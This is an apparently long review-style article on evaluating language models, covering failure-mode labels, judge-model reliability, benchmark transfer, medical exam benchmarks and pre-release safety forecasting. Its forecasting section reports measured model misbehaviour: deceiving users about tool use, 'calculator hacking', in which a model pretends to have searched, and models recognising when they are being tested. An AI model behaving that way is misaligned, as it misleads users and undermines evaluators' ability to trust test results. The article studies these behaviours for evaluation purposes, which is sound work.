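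A long list of failure modes like MAST's is less useful to a buyer choosing a model. Knowing that task derailment is the most common failure doesn't help the buyer decide how to change the tests. Overfitting calls for new test questions, shift fragility for different test conditions, rubric misalignment for having users judge the answers, and interaction failure for live conversations. These four categories also apply more widely, since any test can have a faulty grader, whereas three MAST modes occur only when agents share a process.

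The argument against classifying failures by cause is that causes are rarely visible. Even OpenAI, which knew its model, tests and users, offered only suspected causes for the GPT-4o episode. A label that names the wrong cause can also do more harm than one that accurately describes the symptom, because people then run the wrong test.

It therefore makes sense to record the symptom first and treat the cause as a hypothesis. The airline could replace only the outdated page, then resend the passenger's messages to the chatbot several times. If the false answer disappears, the old page was part of the cause. Adding the check on fare rules would also remove the false answer, but the airline still wouldn't know whether the page or the model had been at fault.

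## How reliably can a failure be assigned to a mode?

An evaluator can assign a failure to a mode by reading the transcript and picking a label, or by running an experiment that changes one thing to see whether the failure goes away. Labelling needs only the transcript, so a judge model can label thousands of failures with little effort, but another judge may label them differently. An experiment takes more work and requires a system the evaluator can rerun, but it tests the suspected cause directly.

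### How the order of tests decides the result

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) began as a comparison of how twelve models fail at school mathematics and became a study of the failure labels themselves. The models attempted word problems in eleven languages. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, received each question, the correct answer and the model's output. It judged whether the final answer was right and checked for evidence of three failure categories. In "compositional collapse", a model identifies a necessary part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, but later drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right, but a later error spreads through the rest. The third category covers broken output formats, and a residual category covers everything else.

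The judge looked for each category separately, so one failure could show evidence of several. A program gave every failure a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match.

For example, suppose a model fails ten problems. Two of the failures show only collapse, three show only drift, and five show both.

| Order of tests | Labelled collapse | Labelled drift |
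|---|---|---|
| Collapse first | 7 | 3 |
| Drift first | 2 | 8 |

Both rows cover the same ten transcripts, but collapse accounts for 70% of failures in one and 20% in the other. The program assigns each failure to the first category it fits, so a category's share is highest when it is tested first and lowest when it is tested last. The difference is the share of failures that fit both that category and at least one other, here five in ten.

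The overlap in the real data was just as large. Of 2,316 graded records, 1,546 were failures, and 50.1% of these fitted more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift together. When Beesetty tested for collapse first, it was the most common failure in all twelve models. Testing for drift first, with nothing else changed, made drift the most common in eleven of them. Across the six possible orders of the three categories, collapse made up 26.4% to 76.4% of failures, and drift 14.9% to 64.7%. Each was the most common failure in three of the six orders.

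The overlap also varied between models, from 10.9% of failures for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72.3% for Neural-Chat-7b, which solved fewer than 1% of the problems. The order of tests therefore affects some models' results much more than others'. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose most common failure stayed the same when the test for drift came first. But it was also the judge, so Beesetty can't tell whether its failures were clearer or it graded its own answers more favourably.

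The share of failures with any evidence of collapse, which ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across the models, doesn't depend on the order. It still depends on whether the judge recognises collapse correctly.

### Agreement on the answer but not on the category

To check the judge, Beesetty asked native speakers of all eleven languages, one for each, to read 179 transcripts. They decided whether the final answer was right. If it was wrong, they also said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it, which is a plain description of collapse. On correctness, they agreed with the judge in 97.8% of cases, a kappa of 0.932. On collapse, kappa was 0.093. These are the 142 transcripts whose answers the native speakers considered wrong:

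| | Judge: collapse | Judge: no collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker: collapse | 38 | 14 |
| Native speaker: no collapse | 56 | 34 |

The two sides agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 transcripts, or 50.7%. The judge found collapse in 66.2% of the transcripts and the native speakers in 36.6%. Two raters who handed out labels at random at these rates would agree on 0.662 · 0.366 + 0.338 · 0.634, or 45.7%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

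κ = (0.507 − 0.457)/(1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09

A kappa this low could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that the judge applied it badly. Beesetty therefore had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 transcripts without seeing the first labels. On the 121 transcripts where both speakers gave a definite answer, their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither set of labels had a kappa above 0.094 with the judge. People could evidently apply the category, so the problem was the judge or its instructions.

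Two other judge models, given the original instructions, didn't match the human labels either. One, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed somewhat with Claude Sonnet 5 (0.348) but hardly at all with the human labelers (at most 0.090). Agreement between judge models is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right.

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions that the people had received. On the 106 transcripts where it and both human raters gave definite answers, its kappa with the second set of human labels rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The model and the transcripts had stayed the same, so the original instructions must have caused most of the disagreement. They differed from the human ones in four ways:

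- They counted parts of a problem that a model had invented, as well as parts it had noticed.
- They asked for evidence of every category in every transcript, which may have encouraged the judge to find some.
- They gave no example.
- They told the judge to work from the official answer.

The experiment changed all four at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. The people and the re-instructed judge saw the same example, so some of their agreement may come from reading the category equally narrowly. The study has a single author and covers one category, which the author defined, and its problems have only eight distinct structures. The share of failures that overlap may not be half in another taxonomy, but anyone who assigns single labels in a fixed order can get the same effect.

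### A clause missing from two translations

Over the whole sample, the judge found collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did. Beesetty split the comparison by language and found that nearly all of the excess came from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali, so it no longer looked like the result of a biased judge. Telugu and Bengali appeared in only one round of the test, which consisted of two problems, so Beesetty read those problems.

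In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", which makes 702 spotted puppies. The other owners' dogs have 99 more, so 801 of the 900 puppies have spots and the official answer is 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations of both problems mention the puppies but not their spots. A reader of these versions can count only the other owners' 99 spotted puppies, which gives 99/900, or 11%.

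All twelve models scored 0% on this round in both languages. In the Bengali transcripts, the models typically answered 11%, which was correct for the question as translated. The judge compared this with 89% and concluded that the models had noticed Ibrahim's puppies and then misused them. It labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese transcripts as collapse, while the two groups of native speakers gave that label to only 4 and 8. One reviewer wrote, unprompted, that the model had counted no spots on these puppies "because spots were not mentioned".

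Of the four failure modes, this is rubric misalignment, because the answer key marked correct answers as wrong. The labels had made it look like a reasoning failure.

Outside this round, the judge found collapse only 1.17 times as often as the native speakers. But kappa rose only to 0.180, so they still disagreed about which transcripts showed collapse, despite similar totals. An automatic check that compares the numbers in each translation had already found other faults, including one in a Chinese problem where the translator had dropped the number of vacant apartments, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. The check missed the spotted puppies error because that translation kept every number.

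### Labels for agents

Runs by teams of agents are longer and harder to label. In *ForestBench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare how such teams collaborate by turning each run into a graph of who passed information to whom. They also had a language model label the failures. To test how much the wording of its rubric mattered, they gave the model the same 100 runs with the original rubric, a shortened one and one with two worked examples.

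| Question | Kappa between wordings |
|---|---|
| What was wrong with the way the team was organised? | 0.129–0.351 |
| What was wrong with the content? | 0.331–0.470 |
| Did a later agent catch the error? | 0.388–0.621 |
| Where did the first error occur? | 0.537–0.616 |

The judge located errors more consistently than it classified them. Its labels for structural failures, such as a missing role or a redundant loop, changed so much with the rubric's wording that if two studies report different rates of these failures, the difference could come from their rubrics alone.

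A second test by Chen and colleagues seems to contradict this, but its measure of agreement isn't corrected for chance. Three different judge models used one rubric, and at least two of them agreed on the structural label in 93.5% of 138 runs. If each judge labelled 80% of runs "ok" at random, at least two would choose "ok" in about 90% of runs (0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2). At least two judges also agreed in every run on whether a later agent caught the error, which is inevitable if the only answers are yes and no. Chen and colleagues use the labels only to suggest broad directions for repair, not to calculate the benchmark's scores.

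Fixed rules avoid the problem of wording. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) defined seven failure modes for agents that use tools and gave each failed run the first mode whose rule applied. A run that reaches the turn limit counts as "livelock". A run counts as "rejected and stuck" if the system refused at least one call and the agent carried out too few actions. An agent that repeats a refused call until it runs out of turns fits both rules. Its run is labeled "livelock" because that rule is checked first, so the order of the rules matters here too.

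Rules always give the same run the same label, but that label can still describe the failure poorly. Liu and colleagues audited their automatic labels by having three language models label 150 failed runs without seeing those labels. At least two of the three models agreed on 88% of the runs. The models never chose two of the seven modes, because the rules for those modes rely on technical flags that the models hadn't received. Those two modes accounted for 45 of the 150 automatic labels. For the other five modes, the automatic label matched the majority label in 77% of cases. No people took part in the audit. Liu and colleagues use the labels to compare overall patterns, not to explain individual runs.

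### Changing one thing at a time

An agent's tools come with a schema, which lists the functions the agent can call and the information each one needs. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues rewrote the schema in 31 ways while keeping the 2,748 tasks, the available actions and the scoring the same. One rewrite merged all the functions for a subject, such as heating controls, into a single function with a menu of operations. With this rewrite, the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 77% to 7% and that of Gemma-4-12B from 79% to 0%.

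After the first change, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-12B looked almost equally bad, but a second change showed that their failures had different causes. Instead of refusing calls written in the wrong form, the system now carried out the action each call evidently meant. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 69 points, so it had been choosing the right actions but writing them in the old form. Gemma-4-12B gained almost nothing, so something else must have caused its failures.

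For the gap between a benchmark score and value in use, four comparisons correspond to the four failure modes:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Public test items against fresh ones | Kind of item, setup, grader | Overfitting to the test |
| Fresh items against altered inputs or a different setup | Task, grader | Shift fragility |
| The original grades against grades from the people served | The outputs | Rubric misalignment |
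| The whole request in one message against the same request in several | Information, grader | Interaction failure |

A lower score on new test items can be attributed to overfitting only if the new items are no harder than the old ones. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new items testing safety, privacy, false statements and excessive refusals, and selected them partly for difficulty and for how well they distinguished between models. GPT-4o's safety score was 97.3% on the existing tests and 68.0% on the new items. Because of how the new items were selected, this drop can't be read as overfitting.

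Altered inputs are misleading if the alteration changes the task, as the translation of the puppy problem did, presumably by accident. A person who solves the altered version without seeing the official answer can catch such mistakes. A change of setup can also alter more than the experimenter intended. When Liu and colleagues' system carried out badly written calls, the agent no longer received an error message. With another way of grouping the functions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points lower when its badly written calls were carried out than when it received an error and could try again.

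When regrading gives a different result, the second grader may be the one that is wrong. Deniz and colleagues had two judge models grade the same responses to harmful requests. The first judged 75% of them safe on average, and the second, LlamaGuard 4, judged 96% safe. LlamaGuard 4 has no category for several of the harms in the test, such as manipulation and harassment, so it tends to judge such responses safe. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The first judge's safety rate for Gemma-3-27B is 13.5% in this comparison and 85.5% in the main results. Regrading by users doesn't depend on a model's list of harms, but users can miss factual errors that an answer key would catch.

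Rewording a request to split it over several messages can lose information, so Laban and colleagues also sent the reworded parts in a single message. A simulated user may still leave out part of the request, so the evaluator has to check what the model was told.

All four comparisons also need a repeat run with the setup unchanged, because a model can fail a task once and pass it the next time. Suppose a model fails 100 tasks, then passes 45 of them after an evaluator changes the setup. If it would have passed 30 on a second attempt anyway, the change explains only 15.

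Experiments can assign one failure to two causes, just as labels can. In the invented airline example, either replacing the outdated page or checking answers against the current rules would remove the false answer. If the airline tested the two repairs separately, each would get full credit for the same conversation, and the shares of credit would add up to more than 100%. If an analyst gives all the credit to whichever repair came first, the result again depends on the order.

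### Faulty benchmark or weak model?

When an old benchmark and a new one rank models differently, the fault may lie in either benchmark or in the models. Deniz and colleagues propose a rule for telling these apart, which treats the difference only as a reason to look closer. The evaluator breaks the old benchmark's overall score into its separate tests and compares the results of each with the new ranking. If only tests of one kind differ from the new ranking, the rule points to how the old benchmark was put together. If all the tests differ from it about equally, the rule points to weaknesses in particular models.

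Deniz and colleagues applied the rule to a safety score that averages nine existing tests. The ranking by this score had almost no relation to the ranking on new harmful requests, with a Kendall's tau of −0.016. Seven of the nine tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the ranking by their average agreed fairly well with the ranking on the new requests, with a tau of 0.670. The other two scan a model's output for harmful language, and the ranking by their average had a tau of −0.121. Deniz and colleagues conclude that the overall score mixes two different abilities, which hid the agreement on refusals.

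The result depends on which models are compared. The same nine-test score had a tau of 0.467 with the new ranking on ten models that another leaderboard, HELM Safety, also covers. None of these ten belongs to the Qwen 3.5 family, whose members handled 98% to 99% of the new harmful requests safely but scored about 42% on one of the two output tests. This family probably accounts for much of the near-zero result. Separating the tests didn't help on HELM Safety, where averaging only the refusal tests gave a tau of 0.511, compared with 0.600 for the published overall score.

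The rule can also give the wrong answer. A model can have a real weakness that shows up in only one kind of test. In the privacy part of SSP-Bench, GPT-5 mini revealed personal data in 93.4% of cases when asked to paraphrase a confidential document, but never when the request looked like a database query. If only one test in an old benchmark involved paraphrasing, the rule would assign the model's fault to the benchmark. Conversely, a bad grader on the new items could produce disagreement with every old test, and the rule would assign the grader's fault to the models. A pattern of disagreement is therefore a good way to choose the next experiment, but that experiment is still needed to identify the cause of the failure.

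### Before comparing failure rates

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models. The first two, which need only the existing verdicts, are to count the failures that fit more than one category and to reassign the labels in a different order. If the most common label changes, it is better to publish the share of failures that fit each category, including failures that fit several.

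The third check is to have people label a sample. Two people should label each transcript, because with only one labeler, Beesetty would have blamed the category instead of the judge's instructions. The judge should work from the same instructions as the people, including the option to answer "unclear", which the second group of native speakers used for 21 of 142 transcripts. The sample also has to include difficult cases. An early sample covered the six languages in which the models did best. The judge found collapse in 62.1% of those transcripts and the native speakers in 58.6%, but kappa was only 0.280.

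If the judge finds a category more often than people do, the fourth check is to identify the test items that account for the difference and read them. Beesetty found the missing spots this way.

Even when these checks are passed, a sound comparison needs enough labelled failures from each model. Of the 179 transcripts in Beesetty's sample, 41 came from four models left out of the main results. The twelve models compared therefore had fewer than 12 transcripts each on average, too few to tell whether a different rater would change their ranking by failure rate. A low kappa doesn't prove that such a ranking is wrong, because errors on individual transcripts can cancel out in a total, but it does make the labels a poor basis for deciding how to repair any particular failure.

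Evaluators should allow several labels when a failure can fit more than one and each would need its own repair. The airline's conversation should carry one label for the outdated page and another for the judge model that passed the answer. The published percentages will then add up to more than 100%, and evaluators should list the most frequent combinations beside them. A single label is reasonable when the definitions exclude one another, or when a company has to send each failure to one team. In the second case, the company decides which label takes priority, and readers need to know that order to interpret the percentages.

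## Which tests predict performance in use?

A buyer who can't find out why models fail can still choose well if a test predicts which of them will do best. Predictive validity is how well scores or ranks on a test predict those outside it. Measuring it requires a criterion, an outcome outside the test, such as METR's question of whether maintainers would merge a patch. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, take the idea from psychological testing. Psychologists call validity predictive when the test comes before the criterion, and concurrent when they measure both at about the same time. Outcomes from real use are slow to collect and often private, so researchers frequently settle for a second test as the criterion.

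### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. In this invented example, a company compares five models' benchmark scores with their success rates in two of its products.

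| Model | Benchmark | Product 1 | Product 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 66% | 70.1% |
| B | 80% | 69% | 70.3% |
| C | 75% | 60% | 69.8% |
| D | 71% | 48% | 70.4% |
| E | 66% | 52% | 70.0% |

In product 1, the models rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. In product 2, they rank 3, 2, 5, 1 and 4, the squared differences add up to 18, and ρ is only 0.1. Yet a company that picks model A for its benchmark score loses 3 points in product 1 and only 0.3 points in product 2. The models are nearly tied in product 2, which makes both the correlation and the loss from choosing the wrong model small.

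With few models, the correlation can be misleadingly high or low. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and eight of these give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so a random order would score that high about one time in 15.

Noise lowers correlations too. If two runs of the same test correlate at r₁, and two measurements of the criterion correlate at r₂, a perfect underlying relationship will appear as a correlation of about √(r₁·r₂). If both are 0.7, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.7. The formula is for ordinary correlations and is only approximate for rank correlations. A low correlation is therefore good evidence against transfer only if there are many models, their scores are well separated, and repeated runs agree.

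### A competition with hidden tasks

The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge compared public scores with hidden ones. Teams built agents that answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which of a chiller's faults its sensors can detect. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes two tracks. Teams changed how an agent plans its work in the planning track and how it carries out a given plan in the execution track. Every team used the same language model, Llama-3-70B, so the rankings compare the prompts and code around it.

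Teams received a public score based on 11 pass-or-fail scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best submission on 11 hidden scenarios. Although 149 teams registered, only 20 planning and 13 execution entries were run on the hidden scenarios. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, by Patel and colleagues, reuses the results and is the source of the intervals in the last row, which show the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with the data.

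| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Correlation between public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 95% interval | 0.35 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

Thirteen entries are too few to support the retrospective's conclusion that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. The interval is consistent with public scores being either moderately useful or badly misleading. Each scenario is worth 9 points, and many teams were tied. The public leader fell from eight scenarios passed to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven. With so few entries, a few changes of this size are enough to decide the result.

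The planning correlation is firmer, though it may rest on 11 teams instead of 20. An appendix gives it as 0.62, with a significance level that fits the smaller number. The public planning scores also separated teams poorly. A submission with only cosmetic changes to the organisers' template scored 72.73%, the same as one with a prompt nearly twelve times as long. Part of the 11-point average drop in planning could be the winner's curse, since the organisers selected each team's best public result.

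Neither figure measures performance in use, because no maintenance crew worked with these agents. The hidden scenarios were also much like the public ones. Those listed in the retrospective are again about chillers, although it describes the hidden scenarios as coming from unseen classes of equipment. In one public scenario, the agent must retrieve all events at a certain chiller in June 2020, and in its hidden counterpart, the agent must retrieve those from the first week of that month.

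One component of the final ranking was supposed to count for 10% of the score, but the organisers measured it from 0 to 1 and the others from 0 to 100, so it counted for almost nothing. Putting it on the same scale would have changed the winner. When Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scales and track weights, the official winner came first in 44% of them.

### A proposal to rank agents by transfer

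*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a June 2026 position paper with the same lead author, uses the competition to argue that leaderboards should rank agents by how well their results transfer. Patel and colleagues also want leaderboards to report twelve "tiers" of measurement. Seven come from earlier benchmarks: task success, correct tool use, planning quality, a profile of separate abilities, cost, failure types, and reproducibility. The other five come from fourteen projects that extended AssetOpsBench: software overhead, multi-turn conversations, the effect of extended reasoning, the use of retrieved knowledge, and checks on the evidence for an answer.

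One of these projects shows how a single average can mislead. Turning on extended reasoning raised the share of clear answers from 61% to 92% and made the agent about a fifth slower, but did not change its data retrieval. A buyer who only needs the right data would get a slower agent and no benefit. The projects are unpublished, several are student coursework, and nobody has tested whether the twelve tiers measure separate things.

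The paper proposes three tests of transfer, from mild to severe:

1. **Held-out scenarios:** split a benchmark at random and compare the rankings on the two parts. Passing this test means little, but failing it is serious.
2. **Transfer across subsets:** rank the agents on all kinds of equipment but one, then test them on the one left out, for instance hydraulic pumps.
3. **Altered wording:** paraphrase the request, rename the equipment, shift the time window or add irrelevant details.

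The third test needs care because an alteration can change the correct answer. One suggested alteration replaces "last week" with "two weeks ago to one week ago", which many people would take to mean a different week.

To rank an agent configuration c, Patel and colleagues propose the score

PV(c) = α·Ȳ_c − β·σ_c − γ·IQR_c

Ȳ_c is the configuration's mean score on the benchmark, and σ_c measures how much its rank varies across the three tests. IQR_c is the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores on individual scenarios. The weights α, β and γ have not been fitted yet, and the form of the equation is provisional.

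The formula has problems that fitting won't necessarily solve. If the mean is a fraction between 0 and 1 and instability is measured in rank positions, then with equal weights, one position counts as much as the whole distance from 0% to 100% success. A similar mismatch in scales spoiled the competition's score. If scenarios are pass-or-fail, the spread is 1 for a configuration that passes 74% of them but 0 for one that passes 76%. Finally, the score includes σ_c, which uses ranks from the same tests that the score is supposed to forecast.

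Patel and colleagues commit to publishing their position as refuted if a controlled experiment doesn't meet these conditions:

- The correlation between benchmark ranks and ranks on new tasks is below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests.
- In at least 10% of random splits, configurations in the benchmark's top three fall out of the top five on new tasks.
- Higher average scores go with less stable results, with a correlation above 0.2.
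- The top ten by PV and the top ten by average score have an overlap below 0.85, where the overlap is the number of shared entries divided by the number of different entries in the two lists.

Stating such conditions in advance is unusual and welcome, but some of them are too easy to meet. Two noisy tests can correlate below 0.85 even if the underlying ranking transfers perfectly, and near-ties can push a leading model out of the top five. Two top tens that differ by a single entry share nine of eleven distinct entries, and that overlap of 0.82 is enough to meet the last condition.

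The paper contains no new experiments. Its evidence comes from one industrial field, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on real outcomes, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it causes. They cite one study with a broader range of tasks, Exgentic (2026), which found correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between rankings of general-purpose agents on six benchmarks. Rankings on one benchmark would therefore predict rankings on another well for some pairs and poorly for others. Benchmarks that test different kinds of work can be expected to disagree somewhat.

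Older tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding may not predict performance on agent tasks well. *APTBench* (2025) compared models' results on five of these tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, with their results on software repair, command-line work and customer service. The correlations were weak and mostly negative. They don't show that knowledge makes agents worse, because a weak negative correlation can also come from a small group of models with similar scores.

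### Exam scores and patient records

Hospital records are a better criterion than a second benchmark because they show what doctors decided about real patients. Alaa and colleagues matched each licensing exam question in MedQA with ten cases from a large academic medical centre in which the doctor's assessment and plan included the drug or diagnosis that answers the question. They tested seven models on both the questions and the cases.

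| Model | Exam questions | Patient cases | Patient cases after a correct exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.04. With seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.74, so this result is even less conclusive than the one for the execution track. GPT-4 failed to respond to many of the patient notes, which lowered its result but may have little to do with medical knowledge. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the correlation to 0.12.

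Alaa and colleagues find the last column disappointing because it is not far above the models' overall accuracy on patient cases. The exam looks more useful when cases matched to correct exam answers are compared with cases matched to wrong ones. JSL MedLlama answered 61% of the exam questions correctly and got 49% of the cases matched to those questions right. Since it got 37% of all cases right, it must have got only about 18% right after a wrong exam answer. For GPT-4, the corresponding figures are 29% after a correct answer and 26% after a wrong one. For some models, the answer to an exam question therefore indicates how they will do on matching patients, perhaps partly because common illnesses are easier in both settings. This can help a hospital find the subjects in which a model is weak, but not decide which model to buy.

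Models show the same gap between knowledge and its use on a newer benchmark. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 1,536 Chinese-language items written by physicians. Scores ranged from 0.975 to 0.997 on knowledge of guidelines, from 0.292 to 0.658 on standardised cases, and from 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory cases. The models' ranking changed across these three levels, which is unsurprising for the first, where the best and worst scores were only 0.022 apart. On the real-world cases, models were good at picking out relevant clinical information (0.770 on average) but poor at matching it with evidence (0.165) and making recommendations (0.160). A multiple-choice exam wouldn't reveal much of this weakness.

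Doctors' notes are not a measure of patients' outcomes, and evidence from clinics is scarce. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* cites a review that found only four peer-reviewed studies of language models in use in clinical care, all from 2024 and 2025. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) proposes a checklist that gives medical benchmarks points for evidence that their scores correlate with clinical performance. A small-scale clinical validation gets full marks, and a theoretical discussion without data gets half. Bean and colleagues measured how well people did with a model's help and found that exam scores also predicted this poorly.

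### Forecasts from earlier conversations

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can build a test from its users' conversations, then check the forecast after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI, to forecast how often a new model would misbehave:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
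2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have a judge model count unwanted behaviour in these answers, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. After the release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the observed rates, although the forecasts included a change to the method made after the release. The other forecasts were retrospective.

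Forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour. This result looks much better than those from the exams or the competition, but the question was easier. The rates ranged from around one to more than a hundred per 100,000 answers, and such a wide spread raises a correlation, just as near-ties lower it. A forecaster who knew only which kinds of misbehaviour are common and which are rare would also get a high correlation.

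Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the simple prediction that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In the test they had registered in advance, their method was not more accurate overall (p = 0.66). It came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers don't know before a release which rates will change that much, so they can't use the method only where it works best.

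The method was much better at forecasting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's conventional test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of 13. The direction may matter more than the exact rate when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

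The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment, so that any difference from the real rates could only come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the deployed setup, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

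Real conversations also reduce evaluation awareness. A detector model classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of conventional evaluations.

The forecasts estimate how often a model will misbehave, but a buyer also wants to know whether users will get useful help. The same judge model produced the rates before and after release, so if it consistently misses a fault, the forecast can match the observed rate while both are wrong. Testing with real users isn't enough to catch every fault, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o showed. The new model writes only one answer per conversation, so the forecasts don't account for how users would respond to it, though preliminary trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The sample also excludes business accounts, API use and conversations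 with attached files.

OpenAI says it has begun to use the method in its safety reviews before releases. Outside evaluators generally can't do the same because, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies usually can't share private conversations. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also used WildChat to forecast which of two GPT-5-series models would do better on a given kind of misbehaviour, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

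## What does a mixture of failure modes imply for choosing evaluations?

Two models can fall short by the same amount in deployment for different reasons, and so need different tests. Suppose a company is choosing between models A, B and C and knows their scores on a public benchmark. It tests them on new items of the same kind, and then on inputs like those its users send. Finally, experts regrade the answers to those inputs by how valuable they would be to users. The figures are invented.

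| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | 84 | 80 | 88 |
| Fresh items | 82 | 78 | 70 |
| Deployment-like inputs | 66 | 76 | 68 |
| Same answers, regraded by experts | 64 | 60 | 66 |
| Lost to overfitting | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Lost to shift | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Lost to the grader | 2 | 16 | 2 |

The last three rows are the terms of the identity that splits the gap between a public score and value in use. A and B each lose 20 points, but A loses 16 of them to shift and B loses 16 to the grader. C loses 22, 18 of them to overfitting.

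The company should test A separately on each type of input, because its 16-point loss is an average. A may do as well on emails as on the benchmark but fail on most scanned letters, in which case the company could still use it for emails. B needs a new rubric, or human graders if nobody can write a good one. C needs fresh or private items, since its public score is 18 points too high. Adding a thousand public items of the old kind would make the scores of 84, 80 and 88 more precise but wouldn't help with any of these problems.

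### The best model depends on the deployment

C is the best choice for this company, with a value of 66. Other companies could use the same measurements and reach a different answer:

| Deployment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's inputs, experts' standard | 64 | 60 | 66 |
| Benchmark-like inputs, experts' standard | 80 | 62 | 68 |
| Company's inputs, grader's standard | 66 | 76 | 68 |

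If users' requests resemble the benchmark, A's shift loss disappears and A reaches about 80, assuming the grader misjudges answers to those requests by the same 2 points. B leads if the company values exactly what the grader rewards, for example when the answers go into a database that needs only the fields in the answer key.

Some errors don't affect the choice of model. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, study a company that has to assign one model to each kind of work. They prove that adding the same amount to every model's score on one kind of work leaves the best assignment unchanged. A test that is 10 points too hard for A, B and C therefore doesn't affect the choice between them, but a grader that is 16 points too generous to B alone can change it.

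### How many items each test needs

Some of the small losses in the first table could be luck. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n independent items. It is 3.06 points for a score of 75% on 200 items, and √(3.06² + 3.06²), or about 4.3 points, for the difference between two such scores on separate sets of items.

With 200 items per set, a difference is unlikely to be due to chance once it reaches about 8.5 points, twice its standard error. The company can therefore be confident about the losses of 16 and 18 points but not about those of 2 points.

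Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning the size of a test in advance. In a simplified form, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

Here δ is the gap the test should detect, and V is the variance of the difference on a single item. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real gap. For separate sets of items and scores near 75%, V is 2 · 0.75 · 0.25, or 0.375. Detecting a 5-point gap takes 7.84 · 0.375/0.05², or about 1,200 items per set. Detecting a 2-point gap takes more than 7,000. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations and can account for the same items being difficult for both models.

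Giving two models the same items saves money because an unusually hard item tends to lower both scores. The variance of the difference becomes

V = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

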